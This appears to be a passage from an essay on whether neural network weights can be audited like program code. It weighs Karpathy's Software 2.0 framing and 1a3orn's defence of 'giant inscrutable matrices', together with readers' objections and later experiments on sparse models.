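### Weights as code in another language

Other writers deny that weights and programs differ deeply. In *Software 2.0*, Karpathy treats a network as software written in a language that people find unfriendly. The training data and architecture are its source code, training is the compiler, and the weights are the binary. Developers fix a fault by adding examples, much as programmers edit lines of code, and Karpathy imagines a version of GitHub where each change is a dataset edit. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, summarises a later talk that adds a third stage, where the prompt to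 a language model is the source code.

Karpathy also lists ways in which networks are easier to deal with than code, including their small set of operations and the fixed time and memory a forward pass needs.

However, source code specifies a program's behavior more completely than a dataset specifies a network's. The source of the loan program determines the answer to all 64 applications. A dataset with the correct answers to 60 of them leaves four open, so 16 different rules fit it perfectly. The architecture, the random starting weights and the details of training determine which one the network learns. In this respect a dataset is more like a programmer's tests than source code, and passing the tests doesn't rule out an exception for 1011.

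Karpathy lists as a benefit that developers can join two separately trained networks and continue training them so that the parts "meld into an optimal whole". This would be a drawback for an auditor, because the boundary that let a reviewer study one part at a time may no longer be meaningful. Programmers can also blur the boundaries between modules, but they usually regard this as bad practice. Karpathy acknowledges the general problem and expects that people will often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't.

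The parity view therefore remains reasonable as a claim about what weights are, since weights, like a binary, are instructions for a machine. It is weaker as a claim about auditing, because a binary is usually compiled from readable source code, and weights have no such source.

### Whether a rival design would be easier to read

Critics of deep learning often call its models "giant inscrutable matrices", and some want researchers to build AI from more readable components. The blogger 1a3orn replied in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that a readable alternative of equal ability probably does not exist.

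Part of the argument is that artificial neural networks are easier to read than some other known designs. Biological neurons fire at different times, which makes their interactions harder to follow than a sequence of matrix multiplications. In an analogue device, even reading the strength of one connection could take a lot of work. But these designs are all networks too, so the comparison doesn't show that networks are as legible as code.

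1a3orn's more important point is that the complexity comes from the subject the system has to model, so a system built by other means would be just as hard to understand. People write about everything that exists and much that doesn't, so any system that predicts text as well as GPT-4 must represent a great deal about the world. This resembles the description-length argument, but 1a3orn uses this version to defend matrices.

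One reader of *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* objected that if interpretability can turn a network into a readable, high-level program, it makes sense to wish that researchers had worked out how to write such programs directly. 1a3orn replied that such a program can exist without being findable. For example, a ReLU network can be rewritten exactly as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, but a search for that tree that didn't start from the network might never finish. A counterargument in the same exchange was that training does find these algorithms, so a designer who understood the subject might find them with less computation. A separate comment called it extremely likely that some possible model is simpler than GPT-4 and predicts text as well.

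Another reader imagined a team of programmers writing ChatGPT by hand in Python. The program would contain a chess engine, an algebra package, a rhyme checker and a giant list of facts. Changing "Penguins live in Antarctica" to "Penguins live in Canada" would put penguins in its poems about Canada. Such a program could be as long as a weights file, yet an auditor could go straight to the relevant part. The example shows that a complex subject doesn't by itself make a system illegible, although nobody knows how to write the program.

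Others suggested that developers could give systems more structure, much as brains have specialised regions, by connecting several networks through narrow channels or separating a system's goals from its knowledge. One compared this to compiling a program for debugging, which makes it slower but easier to inspect. 1a3orn welcomed such efforts but expected them to reach a limit. Another commenter agreed that inherently readable designs looked hopeless, but argued that superposition and other oddities make networks harder to interpret than the post implied. 1a3orn conceded this.

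Later experiments support a middle position. OpenAI's sparse models need far more computing power than dense models that predict text equally well, but their circuits are much smaller, so the task doesn't account for all the illegibility. The Breakout networks that Astra wrote are also readable, but Breakout has a short solution that a model could write down. The hand-written Python program that predicts all of human text is still a thought experiment, so an auditor who wants that ability has to choose a trained network.
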